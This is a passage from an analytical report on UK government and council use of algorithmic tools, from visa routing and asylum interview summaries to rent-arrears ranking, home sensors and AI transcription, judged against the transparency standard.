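The feedback loop can arise even if every official is honest and careful. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply, and 50 in each group submit false bank statements. Officials check nearly every statement from country A and catch 40 of the 50. They check few from country B and catch 10. The refusal rate for false documents is then 4 per cent for country A and 1 per cent for country B. If the department lists every country above 2 per cent, it will keep checking A closely and B lightly, and next year's figures will seem to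 confirm its choice.

Checking some applications at random avoids this problem. If officials fully checked 200 randomly chosen applications from country B, they would expect to find about eight false statements, the same rate of 4 per cent. Nobody outside the Home Office had the data to work out how strong the effect was in the real tool, and part of the difference between countries may well have been genuine.

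### A case that ended before the hearing

EIN reported that the Home Office had refused to explain how the tool worked, citing an immigration exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Foxglove and the charity JCWI asked for a judicial review in June 2020 (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). They argued that the tool was irrational and that it discriminated by race, which includes nationality under the Equality Act. JCWI's barristers added that it encouraged confirmation bias, because officials were supposed to use the rating to help make the decision itself (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020).

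On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. They denied that the tool was discriminatory, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension took effect on 7 August. The redesign was due by 30 October (Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*) and would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. The home secretary also undertook to carry out and disclose equality and data protection impact assessments for any new system.

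Foxglove called this the first successful judicial review of a government algorithm. It succeeded in that the Home Office dropped the tool, and the claimants avoided the risk of losing in court, as Edward Bridges did in the first round of his case against South Wales Police. But because no judge ruled on the tool, the case didn't settle how far officials can go in sorting people by nationality, whereas the Court of Appeal's judgment in the Bridges case a week later clarified the equality duty of every public body. The Home Office soon needed an answer to the nationality question.

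### Nationality comes back

The first replacement left nationality out. Staff read each application for a visitor visa and looked for four signs that it would be simple:

- the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries;
- the trip would cost no more than 10 per cent of the applicant's annual income;
- the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for two years;
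- the visit would last less than a month.

An application that passed three of the four tests went to a junior official, and the rest went to a more senior one. These tests still favour people from rich countries. Someone who earns £6,000 a year would have to keep the whole trip under £600 to pass the second test, which is hard when flying from Lagos.

On 30 October 2021, exactly a year after the redesign deadline, the Home Office reintroduced a list, authorised by ministers, of nationalities whose applications officials could examine more rigorously. In November the department automated much of the sorting with a Microsoft Access database and named the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

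A country could go on the new list because many of its nationals had claimed asylum in the UK, or because officials had refused many of them on certain grounds, mainly false documents or statements. Past refusals therefore still affect who gets extra scrutiny. Counting only refusals on these grounds is an improvement on counting all refusals, but the example of the bank statements shows why it may not be enough. Neal reported that staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, far more than they used to find. This is good evidence that the checks work, but it also means that a nationality's record can get worse partly because officials are checking its applicants.

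The Home Office has a reasonable case for sorting applications in some way. It handled 1.29 million visitor visa applications in the first nine months of 2022 and could not have examined them all equally closely. Neal's inspectors thought CARS had routed 96 of 100 sampled applications correctly. They concluded that it complied with equality law "on balance", and that most of its 41 profiles for spotting risky applications were very specific.

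Some were much broader. One covered applicants of a single nationality who wanted a six-month visa and applied at a particular place. Its justification was that about 6 per cent of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Applicants who matched it, like everyone else whose application CARS marked as complex, could expect to wait longer. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, officials decided 92 per cent of the simple ones within the target of 15 working days, but only 50 per cent of the complex ones. Yet the Home Office's equality assessments predicted a "minimal" effect on service. Several of the assessments relied on Wikipedia for their statistics, and one cited an article about a different nationality.

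The published policy was also wrong about how staff sorted applications. CARS treated one age group as simple cases and looked at seven years of travel history, but the policy did not mention the age group and gave the period as five years. No public document about CARS disclosed these rules or the practices inspectors found at two visa centres. One centre kept its own notebook of warning signs, which the inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles. The other had to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could find no clear legal basis for this requirement.

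### The published rules and the record

The Home Office (2023) replied that it had already carried out four of Neal's five recommendations. In May it published new rules, the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023), and dropped the word "interim" from the system's name. The sorting now has three steps:

1. CARS(V) compares the application with the risk profiles and with a list of phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from past frauds. A match makes the case complex and usually leads to extra checks.
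2. If nothing matches, it looks for a single strong indicator. Admitting to a criminal record makes a case complex, and a history of keeping to visa conditions can make it simple.
3. If there is no strong indicator either, it looks for nine weaker signs of a simple case. An applicant needs at least three, including one that officials can check against objective evidence or government data. Everyone else is complex.

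Junior officials take the simple cases. They can grant a visa but cannot refuse one, so they must pass any case they have doubts about to a senior official. Senior officials also take the remaining cases, and the rules forbid them to treat the routing as a reason for refusal. This safeguard improves on the old colour ratings, but it depends on officials ignoring something they can see. DWP hides its model's score from caseworkers, whereas the Home Office lets senior officials look up the risk profiles because it thinks they need to know the risk to make an informed decision.

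The ATRS record for CARS(V) was published on 17 December 2024, one of 14 that DSIT announced in *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* (2024). It was still in the government's repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, in early December 2026. Its summary describes a "semi-automated workflow routing solution" that works out the likely complexity of an application from the applicant's "declared attributes". The summary does not say that nationality can be one of these attributes, a point on which the rules, published by the Home Office 19 months before the record, are much clearer.

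| Subject | Streaming tool before the lawsuit | CARS(V) now |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rating the risk of each application | Sending each application to the right grade of official |
| Nationality | Secret list, according to Foxglove | Allowed in risk profiles if ministers have authorised it and data support it, but the rules do not name the countries |
| Other inputs | Home Office refused to explain | Rules describe the kinds of indicator, with the full lists removed |
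| Human decision | An official decided, with the colour as an aid | An official decides and must not rely on the routing |

The rules do not mention any way to challenge the routing. Visitors refused a visa generally have no right of appeal except on human rights grounds, so most can only reapply or seek judicial review. To challenge the routing through judicial review, they would first have to suspect that it had affected the decision.

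In October 2024 an MP asked what had replaced the "AI streaming tool". The minister, Seema Malhotra, answered that neither the old system nor CARS(V) used AI (Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024)). She was probably right, since both seem to apply fixed rules. A register limited to AI tools would therefore have excluded both. The Home Office has also published similar rules for student visas (2023) and refugee family reunion (2025).

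### Summaries of asylum interviews

In 2024 the Home Office began testing two language model tools on asylum claims, where a wrong refusal can send somebody back to persecution. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The main source on both is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

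| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Officials without the tool took about 72 minutes on average to review a transcript, and those with it took about 49, a saving of 23 minutes, or about a third. Officials recorded their own times. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, so other differences between the officials could account for some of the saving.

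Before any official saw the summaries, technical specialists checked them all and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation therefore measured time saved and decision quality only on summaries that had passed. It does not report how long the checks took. If the Home Office used the tool without these checks and the error rate stayed the same, about 90 of every 1,000 cases would reach an official with an inaccurate or incomplete summary.

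The official might not notice. The designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple, so the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. Some users said they saved much less time as a result. Only 26 people answered the survey, and about six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries.

The 9 per cent figure comes from 2024, and a current model would very likely make fewer mistakes. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that models trained mostly on English-language and Western sources may misread interviews with people whose first language is not English. That is plausible, but the trial was too small to test it. The Home Office compared outcomes only for the most common nationality and found no significant difference. It said it would need to keep monitoring to check the other groups.

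### Does a signature take a tool out of scope?

The Home Office says the tools "do not, and cannot" replace any part of the decision. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found their quality similar with and without the tools, and none of the 11 officials interviewed about the summaries thought the summaries had influenced them. If this is enough to show that the tools have no "significant influence" on decisions, they may not need ATRS records.

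But people are poor judges of what has influenced them. A better test would give two groups of officials the same transcript, one group with a complete summary and the other with a summary that omits an important detail. For example, the incomplete summary might leave out an applicant's statement on page 38 that the police came to her sister's house after she had left the country. If officials with that summary refuse her more often, the summary influenced their decisions, even if an official signed the refusal letter.

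The time saved is also evidence of the summary's influence. An official who spends a third less time on a transcript is either reading less of it or reading it with the summary's version of events already in mind. Either way, the official is relying partly on the summary to decide what matters. Under the ATRS policy, a tool that meaningfully assists decisions needs a record. Even a language model that summarises consultation replies for officials needs one, and an asylum interview surely matters more to the person who gave it than a consultation reply does to its author.

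The policy search is harder to judge. Officials still had to open the full country note, but they might never open a relevant note if the chatbot left it out.

Other public bodies have published records for similar tools. One tool summarises referrals for caseworkers who decide whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults, and links each point to the evidence. Another, DWP Ask, finds answers in official guidance. A third types up the spoken decisions of immigration and asylum judges.

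Neither of the Home Office's asylum tools appears to have a transparency record. In June 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group was still calling for the department to register them (*AI in Asylum Decisions*, 2026). The Home Office might once have argued that no record was due, since the pilots had ended and a minister told Parliament that the summary tool had "not yet been rolled out operationally" (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*). That argument would no longer hold if officials are using the tools on real claims, as three barristers assumed in a 2026 legal opinion for Open Rights Group. According to EIN, they concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum decisions were probably unlawful, particularly if applicants were not told. No court has ruled on their opinion.

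The Home Office also says that routing a visa application does not influence the decision, yet it published a record for CARS(V). There seems to be little reason to require a record for a tool that assigns files to officials but not for one that gives officials information about what the files contain.

### What still took a request or a lawsuit

Anyone can now find out, without going to court, that the Home Office sorts visa applications, that nationality may be a factor, and what legal authority the department relies on. A lawyer can also quote the rule that officials must not refuse an application on the basis of how it was sorted. The department would not explain any of this in early 2020.

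Only part of what the public knows about these tools comes from the ATRS. The Home Office first published its routing rules on 12 August 2020, nine days after its lawyers' letter and more than a year before the standard existed. The most revealing facts about CARS, including the delays, the unofficial notebook and the reliance on Wikipedia, came from inspectors who could visit the offices and read the files. But the Home Office removed the criteria used in the risk profiles from the published version of the inspectors' report.

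Requests for information have had mixed results. The Home Office refused Foxglove's request for the equality assessment of the asylum summary tool, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The department's evaluation cites the equality assessments as proof that both tools it covers comply with the law. Requesters did get some documents about another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which helps enforcement staff choose what to work on next. But the ICO let the Home Office keep the remaining redactions under an exemption that protects immigration controls.

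In 2020 the home secretary settled a lawsuit about visas by promising to disclose the equality assessments for whatever replaced the streaming tool. The ATRS does not require the Home Office to disclose such assessments for asylum tools.

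## Council tools that score or monitor residents: Camden's rent arrears pilot

Councils can choose whether to publish ATRS records. On 28 January 2025 Camden, a London borough with about 23,000 council tenants' rent accounts, published one for RentSense, software that suggests which tenants in arrears housing officers should contact first. The council had planned a six-month pilot. Camden was much franker in its record than DWP was in its record on the Universal Credit advances model, including about how little it knew about the software it was trying out.

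### Finding the tenants who need a call

Camden's tenants owed nearly £18 million in rent in December 2023, the second-highest total in London. Officers could see each tenant's debt in the council's housing system but had no effective way to decide whom to contact first. Some tenants pay weekly and others fortnightly, four-weekly or monthly, often in several parts, so a tenant who is in debt on a given day may not be falling behind.

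In a hypothetical case, two tenants each have a rent of £120 a week. Tenant A pays £480 every four weeks, so she always owes £360 after the third week. Tenant B has paid weekly for years but has just missed two payments, so he owes £240. A list sorted by debt would put Tenant A first, although Tenant B is the one who may be in trouble.

RentSense looks for changes in payment patterns. Its supplier, Mobysoft, copies data from the rent accounts every day, including the date, amount and type of each transaction (such as direct debit, housing benefit or cash). A machine learning model then predicts who will pay. According to Camden Council, officers see tenants' names and contact details on screen, but the algorithms do not use them. The council does not send Mobysoft any social services records or data on under-18s.

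At the start of each week, every officer gets a ranked list of tenants to contact. The list gives a reason for each tenant, such as "Arrangement Broken" or "Housing Benefit Has Reduced", which explains why the tenant is on the list but not their position on it. The officer considers the rest of the case and decides whether to act. After dealing with a case, the officer ticks a box to remove it from the list and writes up the details in the housing system.

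Landlords can adjust the tool, for instance by changing the smallest debt that counts as arrears or switching some of the rules on or off. Two councils using the same software could therefore treat similar tenants differently. Camden has not published its settings.

### What Mobysoft kept to itself

Mobysoft would not explain to Camden how the algorithms weigh different factors, because it considers this its intellectual property. It also did not share the model's version number, though this would be of little use to a competitor. Mobysoft does publish a 17-page *RentSense Service Description 2024/25* (2026) for potential buyers on a government marketplace.

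The only performance figure in the record is Mobysoft's own claim that accuracy is "typically 95%+", which it says more than 230 social landlords have validated. If 50 of 1,000 tenants were going to miss their next payment, a model that predicted everyone would pay would be 95 per cent accurate without finding any of the 50. To judge RentSense, Camden would need to know the tool's precision and recall for the council's own tenants.

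Camden lists seven risks, including that officers might treat a prediction as fact and that the tool might put the wrong tenants on the list or leave out tenants who need help. The council addresses the first of these with training and checks by managers. For tenants left off the list, it relies on Mobysoft's own checks of its forecasts. An officer can correct a bad recommendation but may never look at a tenant the software missed.

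The seventh risk is that the council does not know how the algorithms work. Camden argues that this matters less because the tool uses no data on characteristics such as ethnicity or health. This is weak reassurance because payment by housing benefit can indicate a tenant's age or disability. But the council also planned to compare the recommendations with equality data it already held, to see whether the tool picked out some groups more often. Since the South Wales Police judgment, public bodies should make this kind of check when a supplier will not explain its product. Camden has the data to do it properly because it knows which tenants were in arrears but not on the list.

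### A contract, but no published results

On 24 April 2025 Camden approved a £241,894 contract with Mobysoft for up to 18 months, according to Open Council Network's *Procurement Strategy and Award of Contract for a Landlord Rent Arrears System* (2025). That is £161,263 for the first year, or about £7 per rent account if the contract covers every account. The ATRS record does not give the pilot's price, start date or end date. In June 2026 it still described RentSense as a pilot.

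The record also contains no results on arrears or bias. Camden Council's *Leaseholder Services & Housing Income update* (2025), presented to councillors that September, reported that arrears had fallen by £1.4 million and that 500 fewer tenants owed rent. RentSense would have covered its annual fee if it accounted for an eighth of that fall, but the update does not mention it. Over the same period, Camden had reorganised its income team and brought its welfare rights advisers into it. According to Camden Council's minutes (2025), officials at the meeting spoke of working with tenants in a more "relational" way.

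Camden could have separated these effects by giving the lists to half of its officers for six months and comparing their tenants' arrears with those of the other officers' tenants. In May 2025, without evidence of this kind, the Government Digital Service described RentSense as a tool that helps the council quickly identify and support people falling behind.

Tenants also cannot tell from the record whether the ranking plays any part in court action. Income team officers now present their own cases in court, so an officer who works through the list may later ask a judge to act against someone on it. Camden mentions clear retention clauses in the contract but does not state how long Mobysoft keeps the data.

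### The rules for a council pilot, step by step

A council that wants to try a tool like RentSense has four legal tasks before it uses tenants' data:

1. It checks whether the project is likely to pose a high risk to people's privacy. If so, it must write a data protection impact assessment, as Camden Council's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* template tells project managers. Using machine learning to profile thousands of tenants' finances very probably qualifies. Camden completed its assessment on 20 March 2024.
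2. It considers how the tool could affect disabled tenants, ethnic minorities and other protected groups. The law does not prescribe a form for this, but a written assessment is the easiest way to prove it. Camden Council reminds staff on its own form that this has to happen before the decision.
3. It agrees written terms with the supplier on what the company may do with the data. Camden put these in the main contract, which also lets Mobysoft use anonymised totals to compare landlords.
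4. It tells tenants how it will use their data. Camden promised to cover RentSense in a privacy notice.

The council must also decide whether the tool makes significant decisions by itself, in which case the safeguards for automated decisions would apply. RentSense probably doesn't, because an officer considers each case and a phone call about rent is a fairly minor consequence. That could change if officers simply worked down the list and sent out legal notices.

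Everything else is optional for a council, including the ATRS record, the AI Playbook, the data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit and publishing the impact assessment. Camden completed the toolkit on the same day as its impact assessment, and its ATRS record links to the council's open data site for the assessment.

Camden's paperwork looks weakest on the second step. The ATRS record lists no equality assessment. The contract decision in April 2025 included one, but by then the pilot was under way or over. The Court of Appeal held that the equality duty applies in full to trials. Camden's plan to test for bias is some evidence that it had thought about equality beforehand, though a court would want to see more evidence.

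The white paper's five principles do not bind the council directly, but each can be turned into a question about RentSense.

| Principle | Question for Camden | Answer in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Does the tool predict well for Camden's own tenants, and will it go on doing so? | The supplier's general accuracy figure |
| Transparency and explainability | Can a tenant find out why an officer rang? | Officers see a reason, but nobody at the council can explain the ranking |
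| Fairness | Do officers contact some groups more often than their arrears justify? | A planned test with no published result |
| Accountability and governance | Who answers for the tool, and can that person inspect it? | The head of the service, who cannot |
| Contestability and redress | How can a tenant correct a mistake or object to repeated calls? | "Not applicable" |

The first question has become more pressing because by September 2025 more than 10,000 Camden residents had moved to Universal Credit, which goes to the tenant, whereas housing benefit often goes straight to the landlord. Years of on-time housing benefit payments are a poor guide to how tenants will manage the rent money themselves. Mobysoft's checks after each payment cycle should detect a general fall in accuracy, but the council would have to check accuracy separately for tenants who had just moved to Universal Credit.

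Camden's answer to the last question is too narrow. The record could have told tenants that they can complain to the council and then to the Housing Ombudsman, and explained how to correct a missing payment. Camden reasoned that a list of people to contact is not a decision, so there is nothing to appeal against. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, which Camden does not have to follow, sorting cases counts as influencing a decision even if an official makes the final decision.

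### One sentence that could keep pilots out

The policy's rule that pilots need records does not apply to councils. Council officers are more likely to start with the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's general guidance, which still contradicted itself on pilots in May 2026, almost 18 months after the policy was published.

The sentence that allows only tools "in the production phase" is probably meant to exclude tools that nobody has used yet, since the sentence before it is about the "pre-deployment phase". In practice the team publishes records of pilots. Camden's record is marked "Beta/Pilot", and visitors to the repository can filter by that phase. A council can safely ignore the sentence, and the government could fix it by adding the words "pilot or".

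An officer who took the guidance literally would wait to publish the record until the pilot was over and the council had signed a long contract. Camden published its record 86 days before it approved the contract, which gave tenants and councillors time to ask about the bias test. It could have published even earlier, because it had finished the impact assessment ten months before it published the record.

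### Bigger bins in West Berkshire

On the same day as Camden, West Berkshire Council published a record for a tool it built in-house to assess requests for a larger rubbish bin. The tool uses the size of the current bin, the number of people in the household, the number of children in nappies and whether anyone produces medical waste that cannot be recycled. If a household does not meet the minimum in the council's policy, the software refuses the request and emails the applicant. Staff review all other requests.

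So the tool with the lowest stakes is the one that refuses people without an official's involvement. A resident who disagrees can reply to the email, and the waste team will look at the case, though the council warns that the answer is unlikely to change. The council tested the software against the decisions staff would have made and still checks a sample. The record does not give the minimum, such as how many people a household needs, but the rules are simple enough to follow once a resident finds the policy.

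The council collects more sensitive data than the record shows. The record mentions only whether a household has medical waste, but West Berkshire Council's privacy notice for the application also lists the names of everyone in the household, the birth dates of children in nappies and the health conditions that cause the waste. Refusing a bin is probably not significant enough to trigger the stricter rules on automated decisions that use health data. Still, the council lists only software tests under impact assessments, so readers cannot tell whether it considered the sensitivity of the data or these rules.

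These decisions also matter more now than when the council wrote the record, because West Berkshire has since moved to emptying black bins every three weeks. The BBC's *Black bin collections to change to every three weeks* reported that larger families and people with medical needs could apply for more space. Council minutes show that West Berkshire declined around 1,600 of 2,372 applications. At the 42 decisions a month given in the record, that many applications would have taken nearly five years. The minutes do not separate the software's refusals from those made by staff.

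Some residents complained to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman about their refusals. One man with a household of five argued that the council had applied its policy inconsistently. The Ombudsman declined to investigate his complaint in *West Berkshire Council (25 010 665)* (2025) because it found too little evidence of fault, and it gave a second resident much the same answer in *West Berkshire Council (25 013 752)* (2026).

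### Sensors in Sutton's homes

The London borough of Sutton uses sensors to monitor older and vulnerable people at home. Its ATRS record, *London Borough of Sutton*, covers a system called Access Assure, which can include motion and door sensors, smart plugs on kettles and other appliances, and fall detectors. The Access Group supplies the software, and Medequip Connect runs the service. About 1,400 people were using at least part of it in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Transparency on public sector AI use fosters trust*, and Sutton expected to reach 2,000.

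The software raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as a resident being in the bathroom for over an hour. It also looks for slow changes, such as more bathroom visits over 90 days, and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise each person's figures in about 120 words. Medequip's staff ring the resident about every alert and send a responder if nobody answers. Margaret Linehan, a resident, told the BBC in *AI sensors used in homes of vulnerable people* that the system had alerted her son when she fancied some late-night tea and biscuits.

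The software uses fixed rules for some alerts and, for others, a machine learning model that learns each resident's routine and looks for departures from it. In testing, the model scored 0.74, meaning it would rate an unusual period as stranger than an ordinary one about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test used data from the supplier's employees, whose routines are unlikely to resemble those of a frail 85-year-old just out of hospital.

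Sutton explains that if this model misses a fall, another alert will probably catch it, but it says much less about false alarms. With 2,000 residents, there would be about 40 unnecessary calls a day if the software wrongly flagged one ordinary day in 50. Staff might then take the alerts less seriously, and residents might ask to have the sensors removed.

The summaries could matter even more than the alerts. People leaving hospital can have the sensors for six weeks, after which the council gets a report as evidence of how much care they still need. A resident who seems to manage well could presumably get less help. The record does not cover that risk, or how staff would notice if a relative had been doing tasks for the resident, such as making tea. The supplier checked about 100 of the language model's reports by hand for invented or inaccurate details, but the record does not give the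 number of errors.

Residents can refuse the service. If someone cannot make that choice, the council supports a decision in the person's best interests, so some people live with the sensors without having agreed to them. Sutton has a data protection impact assessment, but the links beside it in the record lead to privacy notices. Camden ran a similar trial in 2025 and published its full assessment, *Lilli Assistive Technology*. It also told residents plainly that the data would inform decisions to increase or decrease their support.

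### Does the detail match the risk?

All three councils filled in the same template, but what they published depended more on what they and their suppliers knew and were willing to share than on how the tools could affect residents.

| | West Berkshire's bins | Camden's rent arrears | Sutton's sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Space for rubbish | Help with debt, or pressure over it | Emergency help, care and privacy at home |
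| Explanation of the software | Four inputs and a simple rule | Inputs only, since the supplier withheld the rest | A named method for each function |
| Evidence that it works | Tests against staff decisions, without figures | The supplier's accuracy claim | A score from tests on the supplier's employees |
| Risks discussed | Wrong decisions | Seven, including privacy and bias | Missed events and badly handled alerts |
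| Way to object | Reply to the email | "Not applicable" | Refuse the service or complain |

Sutton published the most technical detail, which is useful to specialists and suits the risk. But its discussion of risks is shorter than Camden's, although constant monitoring at home is far more intrusive than a list of rent accounts. It covers data security but no other privacy issues, and it omits the chance that a summary leads to a cut in care. Feryal Clark, then AI minister, suggested in PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* that Sutton's system could be rolled out nationally. Before copying it, other councils would need to know how often it raises false alarms.

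### Nine councils

The Camden, West Berkshire and Sutton records came out in a batch of ten, eight from councils and two from the Greater London Authority and Social Care Wales. DSIT's *AI sensors on fridges and kettles helping vulnerable people to live independently* lists the rest of the batch, which includes a Bristol tool that estimates young people's risk of being without work, education or training, and a Dorset tool that estimates personal budgets for adult care.

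In early June 2026 the repository listed nine councils: the eight already mentioned (Barnet, Bristol, Camden, Dorset, Ealing, Sutton, Warwickshire and West Berkshire) and Leeds. These nine are fewer than 3 per cent of England's councils, and no councils in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland were listed. In January 2025 Clark told Computer Weekly that many more would opt in once they saw the effect on public trust. At most one did in the next 16 months, while the whole repository grew from 33 records to more than 125.

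Neither the government nor the Local Government Association seems to have asked councils why they have not published records. The simplest explanation is that councils don't have to. They may also lack the staff to write the records, or fear the media attention and supplier objections that the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit warns about in its guidance.

In a separate pitch to councils, the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit argued that publishing transparency records would improve trust, help teams ask the right questions when they buy a tool, and let a council "tell your own story". The improvement in trust is still unproven. The claim about buying tools is more convincing, because Camden had to write down that it did not know how RentSense worked, which is useful for a senior manager to know before signing a contract.

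### The willing and the rest

Voluntary disclosure can also be unfair to the councils that take part. Camden was already unusually open. Cities Today reported that it adopted a data charter in 2022, with a yearly residents' panel to look at its projects. It also publishes its impact assessments as a dataset, *DPIA (Data Privacy Impact Assessments)* (2022). Because of its RentSense record, anyone can now ask why it has not released the results of its bias test.

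Other councils use the same software without facing this question. Lambeth agreed to pay £736,950 for two more years of RentSense, according to Open Council Network's *Implementation of RentSense Software* (2025). Rotherham's contract is worth £1.1 million over four years (Open Council Network's *Contract Renewal for Income Recovery System; Mobysoft RentSense* (2023)). Neither council is among the nine in the repository. Bristol City Council is, and it decided to buy RentSense in 2020, but the record it published in the January 2025 batch is for its tool for young people.

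Wigan is not in the repository either. In December 2023, Wigan Council named RentSense in response to a Freedom of Information request about which tools it used to predict whether tenants could pay. It appears to have answered "N/A" to a request for the latest risk assessment. The council later reappointed Mobysoft, arguing in Open Council Network's *Re-appointment of Software provider* that switching to another company "poses significant risks" to tenants' experience and rent collection.

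Councils that have not published ATRS records still face some scrutiny because their contract decisions are public, and these decisions give more information about price than any ATRS record does. But a tenant in Rotherham would need to know the product's name to find the contract, and she would not learn from it how officers use the list or whether anyone has tested it for bias.

It is not clear that publishing has harmed Camden much so far. Ministers and officials have held up its record as a good example, and Clark told Computer Weekly that the public "need to hear about the good stories". But councils that expect praise for publishing have a reason to include the tools that make them look good and omit the awkward ones. This has not always happened, since Bristol and Camden did publish tools that score people, but nobody outside a council can check what it left out.

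## AI transcription in council meetings and social care

Councils also use software that records and transcribes conversations, then drafts minutes, case notes or parts of assessments. Its draft may become the only account of a home visit that a manager reads before deciding how much care to fund, even though the software doesn't score anyone. The charity CARE (2026) reported that 85 local authorities were using such tools in social care, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society.

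### From speech to case note

The tools first use a speech recognition model to turn the recording into a transcript. A language model then rewrites the transcript in the format the officer wants, such as minutes, a list of actions or the headings of an assessment form. The instructions given to the language model determine which information counts as relevant. Camden Council agreed these instructions with its supplier, according to its notice for residents, *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes*.

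Mistakes can happen at either stage. Suppose an 82-year-old woman tells a social worker, "I can't manage the stairs since my fall. My daughter comes when she can, but I don't like to bother her." The errors below are made-up examples.

| Error | Stage | What the note contains | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | Transcript | She can manage the stairs | She seems to need no help getting around |
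| Omission | Summary | Her daughter visits | The council assumes the help is regular |
| Invention | Summary | She has felt low since the fall | Her file shows a symptom she never mentioned |
| Changed tone | Summary | She declines family support | She looks uncooperative |

The omission is probably the hardest to catch, because everything left in the note is true.

Beam, which makes the commercial tool Magic Notes, reports 98 per cent transcription accuracy, according to Newcastle City Council's ATRS record, *Magic Notes*. If that means 98 per cent of words are correct, an hour of continuous speech at 150 words a minute would produce about 180 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but confusing similar words such as "can" and "can't" could reverse the meaning of a sentence. The figure also doesn't cover the tool's summary.

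Mistakes are easier to correct in the minutes of a public meeting than in the record of a social worker's visit. West Berkshire Council's *Privacy notice* describes how an officer edits the AI summary before the council publishes it, while the recording goes on YouTube. A councillor who disputes the minutes can check them against the recording. There is rightly no public recording of a social worker's visit, so the resident depends much more on the officer's check.

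### Minute's trial in 22 councils

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of engineers in central government, built its own transcription tool, Minute. West Berkshire was an early tester. *It only takes a minute* (Rumens, 2025) described a template that i.AI added for planning committees.

In 2025 i.AI offered councils a six-week trial of Minute, with support from the Local Government Association (LGA), and 52 applied. According to the LGA's *Community led innovation in local government*, i.AI chose 25 for the relevance of their plans and a spread of regions, and asked each to nominate 25 users. Twenty-two councils went ahead, with more than 400 users. They tried it in committee meetings, staff supervision, safeguarding reviews and legal case reviews. i.AI collected users' opinions, and all 22 councils completed a questionnaire afterwards.

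Minute was still an "alpha", an early version that may be incomplete or unstable. i.AI had not finished the usual security tests, and the councils had no formal contract, though there was a central agreement on data processing. Each council therefore had to satisfy itself that the tool was safe. Three did so in under two weeks, and nine took more than a month. The councils often asked similar questions about data protection and cyber security but worded them differently. Wokingham, which had tested Minute before the trial, shared its impact assessments for other councils to adapt.

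Three of the chosen councils pulled out after early discussions. The most common reason was that staff lacked time for training and testing. Some staff were already trying several other AI tools. Minute also required a VPN (a private network connection) and a separate login, which did not suit some councils' systems. Live transcription did not work, some devices had trouble recording, and nobody could tell the councils what the tool would eventually cost.

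The LGA recommended more government support for pilots, training in digital skills, and versions of Minute that suit councils with few technical staff. It also asked for clearer guidance on open-source software and a national assurance framework, with standard templates for impact assessments and consent. Its recommendations did not include ATRS records. That was a missed opportunity, because with one good record i.AI could have answered many of the questions that 22 councils asked separately.

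### Local Transcribe and the missing records

After the trial, nine of the 22 councils wanted central government to host Minute and five preferred an open-source version. None chose a commercial host. i.AI published the code that October, but many councils lacked the staff to run it themselves. By September 2026 Minute was closed to new councils and departments, according to i.AI's page *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*.

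MHCLG, the local government ministry, is developing Minute into Local Transcribe. In slides on the ministry's approach, Smith pointed to councils that were paying separately to explore and check similar products, and to the risk of dependence on one supplier. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) names Birmingham, Haringey, Hart, Maidstone and Trafford as partners. Housing officers will use the tool first, including on their phones during home visits.

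As of July, MHCLG planned to start a private beta (a limited live trial) later in 2026 and reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. All English councils could start using the tool for housing from spring 2027 at the earliest, and the ministry wants to extend it to other frontline services that year. Its priorities include social care and support for children with special educational needs.

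Housing is a risky place to start. MHCLG's *Cutting admin not corners* (2026) suggests that AI could help draft personalised housing plans, which set out what a council and a homeless person will each do to find or keep a home. If applicants deliberately and unreasonably refuse to take the agreed steps, the council may be able to end its duty to help them. A plan that includes a step the applicant never agreed to could therefore do real harm.

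MHCLG promises that an officer will review every draft before it reaches a case record. It also plans continuous automated checks of transcription, summaries and bias across protected characteristics. These measures are worthwhile, but a check that only compares the summary with the transcript cannot find words that the software transcribed wrongly. To find those errors, people need to listen to a sample of recordings that includes speakers with regional accents and speech impairments. MHCLG has not announced whether it will publish the results of its checks.

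Neither Minute nor Local Transcribe appears to have an ATRS record. Central government's mandate begins at the "Beta/Pilot" phase, but the LGA calls the Minute trial an "alpha stage pilot", which leaves it unclear whether a record was due. "Pilot" seems the better description, since MHCLG confirms that councils used real case data.

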